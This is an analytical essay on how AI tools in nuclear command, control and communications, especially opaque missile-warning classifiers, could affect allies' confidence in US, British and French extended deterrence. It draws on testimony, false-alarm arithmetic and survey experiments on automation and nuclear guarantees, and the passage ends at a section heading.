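# AI in Nuclear Command Systems and Allies' Confidence in Extended Deterrence

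## Extended deterrence, nuclear command systems and where AI enters them

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's threat to retaliate, if need be with nuclear weapons, for an attack on an ally. The state that makes the threat is called the guarantor. The United States is the largest guarantor, and Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO rely on it. The threat is meant to keep an adversary from attacking and to convince the ally that it can do without nuclear weapons of its own. Assurance is officials' term for what the guarantor says and does to convince the ally that the protection is reliable and that the guarantor will use it with care.

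The threat also depends on the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform the leader, present the options and carry the order to the forces. Together these make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Armed forces have used computers in NC3 since the 1950s and are now working out where artificial intelligence (AI) belongs. Their decisions affect allies, most of whom cannot see inside the system.

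### Why a promise to protect someone else is harder to believe

Nuclear deterrence requires both the capability to inflict unacceptable harm and the resolve to do so, as Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association and a critic of deterrence, said in a July 2026 speech (Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A state has little trouble showing that it would retaliate for a strike on its own cities. A guarantor, which promises to defend an ally, has more trouble showing resolve because keeping its word may mean accepting nuclear strikes on its own territory. Both the adversary and the ally can foresee that the guarantor's leader would have good reasons to hesitate.

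An ally is harder to reassure than an adversary is to deter. Suppose an adversary would gain G by seizing the ally's territory and lose L if the guarantor retaliated, and it puts the chance of retaliation at p. It holds back when p × L is greater than G. Nuclear losses are so large that a small p may be enough. If L is a hundred times G, any chance above 1 per cent deters. The ally, however, must decide whether to stake its survival on p, and few governments would give up the option of their own arsenal for a 1 per cent chance of rescue. A guarantee can therefore be strong enough to deter an adversary and still too weak to reassure an ally. The model is crude, since nobody knows p and leaders in a crisis do not make such calculations, but the difference between deterring and reassuring is real.

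Allies also worry both that the guarantor will fail to act (abandonment) and that it will drag them into a war or nuclear exchange they do not want (entrapment).

### A short history of the guarantees

The US nuclear guarantee dates back to President Eisenhower. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) recounts how he proposed in the mid-1950s to move US nuclear weapons to Europe to help prevent a Soviet attack, and NATO approved. Host countries provided and secured the sites, while US personnel maintained the weapons and kept command and control of them. The most controversial part of the plan would let certain allies carry American bombs on their own aircraft in wartime, which some members of Congress regarded as a loss of US control. By 1966 the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in western Europe.

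The arrangement was looser in Asia, where no ally had a part in delivering American nuclear weapons. The United States put them on ships and on Guam in 1951, in the Philippines in 1957 (largely in secret) and in South Korea in 1958, where the number peaked at about 1,000 by the mid-1960s. It withdrew them from Guam and the Philippines in the late 1970s, and from South Korea after a presidential decision in 1991. Today the only American nuclear weapons deployed to the region are on ballistic missile submarines, and allies there cannot see the weapons or the communication links that would carry an order to them.

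From early on, the guarantees were also meant to stop allies from building nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 to 20 by 1975. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognised five, and Creedon counts the American nuclear umbrella among the reasons allies did not acquire their own weapons.

After the Cold War, the usual question about extended deterrence was whether anyone still needed it. Some NATO governments doubted that American weapons should stay in Europe, and in 2010 the Obama administration disappointed Pacific allies by retiring the nuclear version of a ship-launched cruise missile. Russia's war on Ukraine and its nuclear threats, together with China's build-up, renewed allies' interest in extended deterrence. Sweden and Finland joined NATO, and some members now want to host American weapons.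 But allies now doubt the American commitment. Creedon traces their unease to remarks by senior US officials and to the latest US National Defense Strategy, in which she finds very little about nuclear deterrence. Still, the United States has finished producing a modernised bomb for its forces in Europe, at a cost of about $10 billion over ten years, and plans to have a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, chiefly for the Indo-Pacific, by 2032.

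Britain and France are also changing their nuclear policies. Britain raised the ceiling on its submarine-based arsenal to 260 weapons in 2021 and is rejoining, with F-35 aircraft, the NATO mission that would deliver American nuclear bombs. In July 2025 the two countries concluded the Northwood agreement, under which British representatives attended an exercise of France's strategic air forces for the first time. On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced a concept he calls forward deterrence, which could let allies take part in French nuclear activities and host temporary deployments of French strategic aircraft. If these plans go ahead, a European ally that used to think mainly about one nuclear command system may come to depend on three.

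Russia also gives Belarus a nuclear guarantee. General Stephen Davis, who leads the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate in April 2026 that Moscow now reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against critical conventional threats to Belarus as well as to itself (Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). The public debate about AI and allied confidence, though, concerns the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain and France.

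### What NC3 does, and what people mean by AI in it

Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that NC3 assures allies "by providing visible, reliable control over nuclear forces". He states the underlying requirement as the always/never rule: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order. Allies have an interest in both parts of the rule, because weapons that failed when ordered would leave them unprotected, and weapons that worked without an order could start the war they hoped to avoid.

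US doctrine separates nuclear command and control, meaning the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from NC3, meaning the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which that authority works. Official lists of functions differ slightly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Hays summarises it, has five: detecting and characterising an attack, adaptive planning, conferences for presidential decision-making, receiving and executing orders, and managing the forces. This section groups them under four headings: monitoring and warning, assessment and decision, planning, and the transmission of orders, which here includes the upkeep of forces and equipment. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that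 the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many more networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into them.

"AI" covers at least three kinds of software, and arguments about whether it is "in" NC3 often depend on which kind the speaker means. In rule-based software, engineers write the conditions themselves, such as raising an alert if an object climbs at a certain speed on a certain path. The same input always gives the same output, and an investigator can trace an alert back to the rule behind it. In machine learning, engineers supply examples, such as thousands of radar tracks marked "missile" or "not a missile", and fit a statistical model that separates them. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that stacks many layers of simple computing units, and it is good at complex patterns such as images and signals. Large language models are deep-learning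 systems that developers train on vast amounts of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft options on nearly any subject, which makes them useful to a staff officer but hard to confine to one job.

These distinctions explain two apparently contradictory statements from September 2025. Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology, described AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs and narrow statistical tools as AI, while Shanahan is concerned with newer systems that could shape a leader's judgement. If an official asks a guarantor whether it uses AI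 in NC3, the guarantor can truthfully answer yes or no, depending on which systems it counts as AI.

### Monitoring and warning

This function involves gathering data from satellites, radars and other sensors and deciding whether something is an attack. It has been partly automated for decades. One of the first American air-defence networks, begun in the early 1950s, was called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Mishra and Reiner report that missile early-warning systems still use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) likewise describes today's American early warning as semi-automated, with people interpreting what the machines detect.

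Machine learning could improve several steps in this chain, most obviously by filtering out false tracks. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. A model could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, so detecting faulty sensors may be among the more valuable uses.

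Combining data is further along than classifying it. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, has a tool, Pathfinder, that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. According to Mishra and Reiner, the data previously sat in separate systems and operators could not see the whole.

The clearest sign of what comes next is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a September tender from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The unit wants software that combines video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats, and that shows results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each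 alert and record where the data came from. Its alerts should serve "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", meaning that a person handles each alert, a person watches and can step in, or the alert goes straight to another machine.

The unit describes the tool as being for space and missile threats and does not label it nuclear. Michael Peck's report on the tender, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026), discusses the tool in the context of conventional missile defence, where operators must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors. But an early judgement about whether an object is a missile, and whose missile it is, also matters to a nuclear decision. Shanahan expects AI to affect nuclear decisions mainly through this indirect route, and he calls its integration into systems next to NC3 "all but certain".

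### Assessment and decision

Once a warning arrives, someone has to interpret it, and the president confers with advisers about how to respond. This might take minutes if the United States considered launching before enemy missiles landed, but in other crises leaders could have days or weeks. AI could enter here as a decision-support system, which is software that sorts or assesses information or proposes options for a person who decides. It might merge intelligence reports into a summary, estimate an adversary's intentions or rank possible responses.

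The language US officials use about this function has changed quickly. Mishra and Reiner compare the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, whose drafters promised new technology for "information display and data analysis" and did not mention AI, with the March 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Cotton said the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that there were opportunities to bridge the gap towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture. Because that gap remained, his words are better evidence of intention than of use. He added that a human would stay in the loop. Kimball quotes Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, telling the House a year later that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission".

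Correll's sentence is the strongest official claim of present use, but its scope is unclear. He was speaking of his command's whole mission and of analysing "vast data streams", which could mean intelligence work far from any presidential conference. His remarks in August 2026 are also ambiguous. According to Salem's report in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* from the command's annual symposium, he listed the modernisation of NC3 alongside the integration of AI and autonomous systems, but did not say that the AI was going into NC3.

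None of these official statements places large language models in the nuclear decision process, but Shanahan, writing in 2025, thought them the more immediate danger. US agencies were piloting them for general staff work, and an analyst might use one to draft an assessment that another office then included in advice on nuclear options, with no note of where the text came from. He judged the models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and proposed explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in such assessments. The models have improved a good deal in the year since, so "brittle" may no longer be accurate. His concern about disclosure still applies, because staff are more likely to use a better model but no more likely to say so.

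### Planning

Planners match weapons to targets and prepare options in advance, but they must also be able to revise those options during a crisis. AI could speed up the revision. Kimball worries about a president with little time receiving a menu of countermoves devised by an algorithm, and he wants states to forbid AI-assisted selection of nuclear targets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, however, lists planning and predictive maintenance among the areas where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, provided that people still make the critical judgements.

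The US Air Force has announced a more ordinary upgrade. Davis calls it the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, and says it combines older mission-planning systems into "a single, real-time collaborative tool" and supports communications for senior leaders. He did not say it uses AI. Still, routine updates could later add AI features to software of this kind, because it puts the relevant data in one place in digital form.

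AI is already further along in conventional planning than in nuclear planning, and the boundary between the two is getting thinner. In October 2024 the head of US nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", and Kimball says that the Pentagon intends to integrate the command systems of both. This is awkward for allies, because the planning tool in a joint conventional exercise may come to share components with the one behind the nuclear guarantee, and outsiders will not know which ones.

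### Transmission of orders

Orders have to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews intact, and the recipients have to be sure that the orders are genuine. In the NC3 section of his testimony, Davis said that his command was using machine learning, along with other data analysis, to detect and counter intrusions and denial-of-service attacks on its networks. Such a model learns the normal pattern of network traffic and flags departures from it. Davis did not say which networks it covers or how mature it is, and he added that "a human is always in control". Machine learning can also predict equipment failures from past maintenance records, a supporting use that Mishra and Reiner list as established.

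Automating the launch order itself is a separate, old proposal. In the interview *Nukes and AI* (Schneider, 2026), the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi mentions Dead Hand, or Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built decades before modern machine learning so that a retaliatory strike could go ahead even if an attack had killed the leadership. The Nuclear Threat Initiative judges in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI for automated retaliatory launch is "highly risky and should be avoided". The three Western governments say they agree and have publicly committed to human control. The US Congress also wrote in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities, which bears on whether a missile crew can trust the messages it receives.

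### How much of this is in service

The best outside summary of US practice as of mid-2026 is by Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, published in War on the Rocks in June. Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" for the Department of Defense, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Some nuclear work continues, and their example is NC3 cybersecurity, the same use Davis had described in sworn testimony two months earlier. Since their independent assessment agrees with the testimony, it is reasonable to treat that use as established.

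A contrary account appeared the same month. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that the kind of AI used against Iran is on its way into the nuclear arsenal. The article concentrates on "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a launch and disable the weapons before it happens. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because predicting an enemy launch is intelligence and missile-defence work, and Scharre and Depp themselves name intelligence analysis as a main area of adoption. They differ over whether such work counts as part of the nuclear system. Legally and organisationally it mostly does not, but it plainly matters to an ally wondering what might set off a nuclear crisis nearby.

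Much less is public about Britain and France. The most relevant official text that Kimball cites for either country is a 2022 working paper that they and the United States submitted to the United Nations. In it, the three governments promised to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. It also describes no particular tool, in use or planned, and Kimball's July 2026 collection of official statements includes nothing more specific from either the British or French government. From this evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether either country has AI near its nuclear forces, and this uncertainty matters more now that France is inviting allies closer to its deterrent.

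### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is an outsider's inability to know which algorithms and data a system uses or how it will behave. It can come from secrecy, technical complexity or both. For AI in NC3, it is useful to distinguish two technical sources of opacity, models that nobody can explain and models that nobody has been able to test under real conditions.

The state keeps the system secret. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 tender requires bidders to document their algorithms, models, training data and test data so that the US government can evaluate them. The unit also wants access controls that support work with several partners, so allies may some day receive the system's alerts, but receiving an alert would not entitle them to see the documentation for the model that produced it. How much an ally sees will also vary. Canada runs NORAD jointly with the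 United States and is closer to a tool such as Pathfinder than Poland or Japan is. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, countries may have no means of verifying that others' nuclear weapons remain under human control.

Secrecy is a choice that the guarantor could partly reverse by declassifying a document or briefing a cleared official. But it cannot brief anyone on what it does not know itself, and Shanahan warns that American decision-makers may be unaware that AI has shaped the information in front of them.

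**Deep-learning models are hard to explain, even for their owners.** A deep-learning classifier might examine the infrared trace of a rocket and report "ballistic missile, confidence 0.93". With a rule-based program, an engineer could point to the threshold that the trace crossed. The classifier's answer comes from millions of numerical weights, and an engineer could print every one of them and still be unable to give a reason that a duty officer could check against observations. Some tools highlight which parts of the input mattered most, but this gives only a clue to the reason. According to Mishra and Reiner, this is why nuclear security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "transparent reasoning" along with confidence scores, but whether bidders can supply it for deep networks with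 a two-second delay is an open technical question.

Connecting several models makes matters worse. Shanahan worries that errors could pass from one model to the next, and that some behaviour could emerge only when the models interact. A guarantor could understand each model fairly well and still fail to predict how the combined system will behave.

**The training data are unknown, or contain few real cases.** No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack. A model built to recognise one must learn from test launches, space launches, conventional missile wars and simulations, and an ally will seldom know in what proportions. The difficulty is partly statistical. If a model gets n independent test cases right without error, its owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate, e, is below roughly 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. Thirty error-free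 tests are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. To show a rate below one in a thousand, the owner needs about 3,000 error-free tests.

Even that calculation assumes that the test cases resemble a real attack. An adversary planning a first strike would try to make the strike unlike those cases, using decoys, jamming or a new flight path. Simulation can fill some of the gap, but its designers have to guess the adversary's tricks, and Shanahan doubts that any current simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis. An ally would benefit from learning what data the guarantor used, but more disclosure would not supply the missing cases, which the guarantor's own engineers largely lack too.

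## How hidden algorithms and data affect an ally's confidence

An ally that cannot find out how a warning model behaves, or what data it was trained on, still has to decide how far to rely on the guarantor. It has to guess how likely the guarantor is to act if someone attacks the ally, and how likely the guarantor is to act wrongly when nobody has attacked, for example by putting its nuclear forces on alert, or even firing, because of a false warning. Abandonment is the fear that the guarantor is too unlikely to respond to an attack. Entrapment is mostly the fear that the guarantor is too likely to act when there has been no attack, though it also covers overreaction to a real one. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (Sukin and Seo, 2024) includes the case of a guarantor that answers a real attack with nuclear weapons when its ally would have preferred a conventional reply.

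Both guesses are ranges. A defence ministry might privately put the chance of a response between 60 and 90 per cent. The width of that range matters as much as its middle, because a government planning for its survival has to plan for the worst value in it. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent, a remark quoted in Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*. By that standard, an ally whose range runs from 85 to 99 per cent is not reassured, even though the middle is high. Opacity can do harm without making the guarantor look worse on average, because the ally lacks the information to rule out the worst values.

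### Allies hold both fears at once

Scholars long expected weaker allies to worry mainly about abandonment. Sukin and Seo describe one version, in which the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that America's East Asian partners were less likely to fear entrapment because each has its own bilateral arrangement with Washington and none is bound to join another's war.

In June 2023, Sukin and Seo surveyed 1,029 Australians, 1,003 South Koreans, 1,199 Japanese, 810 Taiwanese and 1,242 Indonesians, with quotas for age and gender. They asked how likely the United States would be to use nuclear weapons if China or North Korea attacked the respondent's country with nuclear weapons, and whether the respondent would approve.

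In every place except Japan, a majority expected American nuclear retaliation. In Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia, fewer people approved of it than expected it. Among Australians, 61 per cent were confident in the guarantee and 49 per cent wanted the United States to carry it out. In Japan, 60 per cent approved of American nuclear use against North Korea, but a smaller share believed it would happen. The questions didn't specify how many weapons the United States would use or against what, so some respondents may have been picturing a much larger war than others. Still, the survey shows that a public can believe in a guarantee without wanting it carried out.

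Fear of entrapment has also shaped policy. In 1954 Britain refused to join an American intervention in Indochina, largely because it feared a wider war with China. Sukin cites John Baylis's finding that worry about American rashness was a crucial reason Britain developed thermonuclear weapons, which British ministers hoped would give them influence over Washington.

### A warning classifier the ally cannot inspect

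A hypothetical example shows how opacity widens the estimates. A guarantor uses a machine-learning classifier to sort tracks from its satellites and radars into "missile attack" and "something else". Some of the data comes from a radar that an ally owns and operates on its own territory. In a typical year, the system processes 1,000 harmless but ambiguous events, such as space launches, falling debris, missile tests, aircraft on odd headings and faulty sensor readings. The false-alarm rate is the share of these events that the classifier labels as an attack. The guarantor has estimated this rate but keeps the estimate secret.

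If the ally's experts can say only that the false-alarm rate lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent, 1,000 events a year would produce an average of 0.1 to 10 false alarms. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady average pace, the chance of at least one during a three-month crisis is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the number expected in those three months. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule from the previous section to each rate.

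| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance of at least one in a three-month crisis | Error-free tests needed to support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 (one a decade) | 2.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 22% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 92% | 300 |

At 0.01 per cent, the ally can treat a false alarm as a rare emergency and prepare with a named contact and a yearly drill. At 1 per cent, it needs staff on duty round the clock who can tell a false alarm from an attack, and a government used to false alarms about every five weeks. An ally that does not know the rate must either pay for the round-the-clock staff or risk doing without them. The table probably understates the number of false alarms in a crisis, because adversaries test missiles, jam radars and move aircraft when tension is high, which would raise the number of ambiguous events.

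The ally also cannot see where the guarantor has set the alarm threshold, which is the score at which the classifier raises an alert. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so an ally afraid of abandonment would want it low and one afraid of entrapment would want it high. The guarantor could change the threshold in an afternoon as a crisis grew, and the ally would have little chance of noticing, since alarms are rare and a real attack has never come.

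Missed warnings reduce the response estimate only slightly if the guarantor could probably still respond. Let r be the chance that the guarantor's leader is willing to act, d the chance that the classifier detects a real attack, and s the chance that the guarantor could still respond after a missed warning. The response estimate is then r × [d + (1 − d) × s]. The attack would be evident once warheads landed, and submarines at sea can retaliate without early warning, so s should be high. If s is 0.95, a classifier that misses one attack in five reduces the response estimate by 1%. If s is 0.5, the reduction is 10%. The ally would mainly lose time to shelter its people, get its aircraft off the ground and fire interceptors. In this example, hidden error rates matter most for the mistake estimate.

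### From a false alarm to a wrong decision

A false alarm does serious harm only if people act on it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up. Another officer in his position might trust the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, use the case to explain the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

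Much depends on that officer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000 and that the classifier would catch 99 per cent of attacks. If it raises one false alarm a decade, about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If it raises ten a year, about one in ten thousand would be. In both cases the officer should doubt nearly every alarm but must still be able to recognise a real one.

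Officers will adapt to the false-alarm rate of their warning system. An officer who sees one alarm in a career, from a machine with an excellent record, has little practice in doubting it. If there are ten a year, officers may stop taking alarms seriously and could dismiss a real warning. An ally that does not know the rate therefore does not know whether to worry more about officers trusting a false alarm or ignoring a real one.

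Now let q be the chance that officers pass on a false alarm as genuine, and suppose the ally can say only that q is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The number of false warnings that reach the guarantor's leaders each year is 1,000 × f × q, where f is the false-alarm rate. This gives one false warning in 100,000 years at the low end and one every ten years at the high end. Uncertainty by a factor of 100 in each of f and q has become uncertainty by a factor of 10,000 in the result. Leaders would still have to believe the warning and decide to act on it, so these figures are not the chance of nuclear war. The calculation also treats f and q as unrelated, which is probably wrong given the two bad habits. But it shows how modest secrecy at several successive steps can leave an ally with almost no idea of the overall risk. A bare promise that a person makes the decision does not reduce this uncertainty,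 because it is compatible with any value of q.

The size of q in a real warning centre has to be inferred. Schwartz and Horowitz take their modern examples of machine failure from outside nuclear forces, such as the automated flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which they blame for fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The aviation evidence makes automation bias in NC3 plausible but does not establish its size, because pilots and missile-warning crews differ in training and in how many independent sources they can check.

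### Decisions too fast for consultation

Allies expect a guarantor to consult them before it takes any action that could provoke a missile attack on them, and consultation takes time. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems caused the stock market to lose around a trillion dollars in minutes. The market recovered, but no one could expect the same after a nuclear exchange. Sukin notes that the need for rapid decisions already makes it hard to bind a guarantor to consult its allies in a nuclear crisis.

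AI could raise or lower an ally's estimate of the risk that its guarantor will make a mistake. Suppose a missile fired at the ally takes ten minutes to arrive, and analysts today need five of them to identify it. A classifier that answers in a few seconds would free nearly all of those five minutes. The guarantor could use them to call the ally's leader or to order strikes on the launchers before the next salvo. Its choice would depend on its procedures, which the ally may not know. A specification sheet listing the classifier's speed would therefore not help the ally decide whether the tool makes a mistake more or less likely.

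Consultation is most at risk before anything has been fired. If software predicts that an adversary is preparing to launch, the guarantor may feel pressure to disable the missiles first, on evidence that only its own analysts have seen. An ally near the adversary could first learn of the operation from the adversary's reaction.

### When the data are the ally's own

In the example, the ally's radar feeds the classifier. The radar may detect launches earlier or from a better angle than the guarantor's sensors, and contributing data gives the ally some claim to be told about the results. But it also creates problems that an ally with no part in the system does not have.

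One problem is technical. The classifier learned to recognize missiles partly from years of tracks from the ally's radar. If the ally upgrades the radar's software, the tracks may look slightly different, and the classifier's error rate for that region could rise even though nobody has changed the model. The ally's engineers do not know that the model is sensitive to the upgrade, and the guarantor's engineers may not know that the upgrade happened. An adversary who learned to spoof the radar could exploit the same weakness.

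If a false alarm began with the ally's radar, the ally would have helped cause the entrapment it feared, and its government would have to answer for that at home. An adversary planning an attack would also have a reason to destroy the radar early. Radar data also reveal the ally's aircraft movements and the gaps in its coverage. Once the guarantor has trained a model on the data, removing their influence is difficult, even if the ally later regrets sharing them.

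The ally does, however, keep a copy of what its radar saw and can compare it with any alarms the guarantor reports, though this comparison is slow to reveal much. If 200 of the 1,000 yearly events fall within the radar's view, a full year without a false alarm shows only that the false-alarm rate for those events is below about 1.5 per cent, which is higher than the top of the range the ally started with. Five years without a false alarm would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent, provided the guarantor had not changed the model during that time.

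### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

So far this section has relied mostly on arithmetic and argument. None of the researchers discussed here has measured the effect directly, which would take an experiment that changed what people in an allied country know about the software behind their guarantor's nuclear forces and then recorded their confidence. The closest work, by Schwartz and Horowitz, concerns an adversary's threats instead of an ally's guarantee.

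The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

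The first sample was 800 members of the British public, surveyed in September 2023. Automation added 12.3 percentage points to the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. The share who strongly opposed crossing it rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake when NATO had not crossed the line. It did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament.

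In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people with a milder text, which left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The main results held, except that the effect on willingness to cross the line, though in the same direction, was no longer statistically significant.

The third sample, surveyed in October 2024, was 117 Members of Parliament. Each MP read both versions, in random order, to get more information from a small group. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and did not think accidents significantly more likely under automation. Yet they were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate under automation, or may have found backing down easier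 to justify to voters.

This study's questions closely resemble the two estimates. The chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line is a response estimate, and the chance that it would fire by mistake is a mistake estimate. Among the public, automation raised both by a similar amount. If the same held for a guarantor, automation would ease allies' fear of abandonment but increase their fear of entrapment. A guarantor's promise of human control should then lower the mistake estimate, but it might also lower the response estimate a little, because a person can hesitate.

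The experiment differs from an ally's situation in several ways. Respondents were judging an enemy, and people may well read more malice or carelessness into an enemy's machine than into an ally's. The experiment automated the launch itself, which the Western guarantors have ruled out, while the classifier only raises an alert. Most important for opacity, respondents knew from confirmed intelligence exactly what the system would do, whereas an ally usually lacks such knowledge of its guarantor's algorithms. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a claim of automation need not be certain to be effective, and that a reasonable non-zero probability might be enough to worry people. If so, mere suspicion of an algorithm could affect confidence. This is plausible, but their experiments held certainty constant and so did not test it.

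The MPs' answers are a reason for caution about using public opinion as a guide to governments. These respondents, the closest to power, found an automated nuclear threat no more believable than an ordinary one and expected no more accidents from it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the first result may be because MPs understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does. The second may be because MPs have more trust that a country would test such a system before using it. With only 117 MPs, the study could also have missed small effects.

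### When a guarantee is too credible

If opacity leaves an ally unsure whether its guarantor will act, making the guarantee look as strong and automatic as possible may not be a good remedy. In *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, Sukin (2020) ran survey experiments on representative samples of South Koreans in 2018 and 2019 and found that support for building a South Korean bomb rose as the guarantee became more credible. Standard theory predicts the opposite because it treats a credible guarantee as a substitute for an arsenal of one's own.

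Some respondents read that the United States would be very likely to use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean attack, others read about a guarantee of low credibility, and a control group read neither. Sukin (2021) summarizes the research in *Yongusil 103* and gives the main figures from 2019. Baseline support for a South Korean nuclear arsenal was 58 per cent, compared with 71 per cent among people who had read that the United States would very probably respond to North Korean nuclear use with nuclear weapons. Of those who supported an arsenal, 72 per cent still did so after learning that sanctions would certainly follow.

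Sukin explains this as fear of "unwanted use", meaning nuclear use by the guarantor that the ally would have avoided. A majority of respondents thought the United States would bring South Korea into an otherwise avoidable conflict, and one wanted an arsenal "to contain the United States". The effect was stronger among people who opposed nuclear use than among those who accepted it, which fits her theory better than the idea that respondents simply liked nuclear weapons. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular belief, also supported the theory. This analysis depends on stronger assumptions than the experiment because she did not assign the belief at random, so the evidence for the 13-point rise is stronger than the evidence for her explanation of it.

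Sukin's second experiment found evidence against a rival explanation, that a text about near-certain American nuclear retaliation makes people want more weapons because it makes the enemy seem more dangerous. In April and May 2021, she presented 1,233 people in Britain with a scenario in which Russia attacked a NATO member. She varied whether the attack was nuclear, whether the likely American response was nuclear or conventional, and whether British officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. If the enemy's apparent danger explained the results, a larger share of supporters of British nuclear investment should have cited defence and deterrence when the guarantee was credible. Instead, 57 per cent did so when it was credible, compared with 65 per cent when it was not.

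The British effects were much smaller than the South Korean ones. Support for investing in British nuclear weapons was 36 per cent among people who read that an American nuclear response was likely, 33 per cent among those who read that it was unlikely, and 30 per cent among those who read that the likely response was conventional. Most of the key coefficients were on the edge of statistical significance. In written answers, only 4 per cent of the reasons people gave for supporting investment concerned avoiding American escalation. Even fewer, 1 per cent, concerned the standard theory's idea that a country's own weapons substitute for an ally's guarantee, and 54 per cent of all respondents agreed that the alliance would bring Britain into a nuclear conflict it could otherwise have avoided. The results suggest that a more credible guarantee did not make Britons feel less need for their own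 weapons, but the evidence that it made them feel more is weak. Britain already has an arsenal, and the survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the result may not apply to Poland or Japan today.

Sukin gives three reasons why a guarantor might take more risks than its ally would. The fighting would happen on or near the ally's territory. The guarantor may also feel obliged to look resolute for the sake of its other allies. And the signals that make a guarantee credible, such as forward deployments and shows of force, can themselves make escalation more likely. Advertising fast, automated warning as proof of readiness would be such a signal. No experiment has shown that allies would react to software as South Koreans reacted to a strong promise, but officials should not assume that a more impressive system will reassure allies more.

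### The case that algorithms hardly matter

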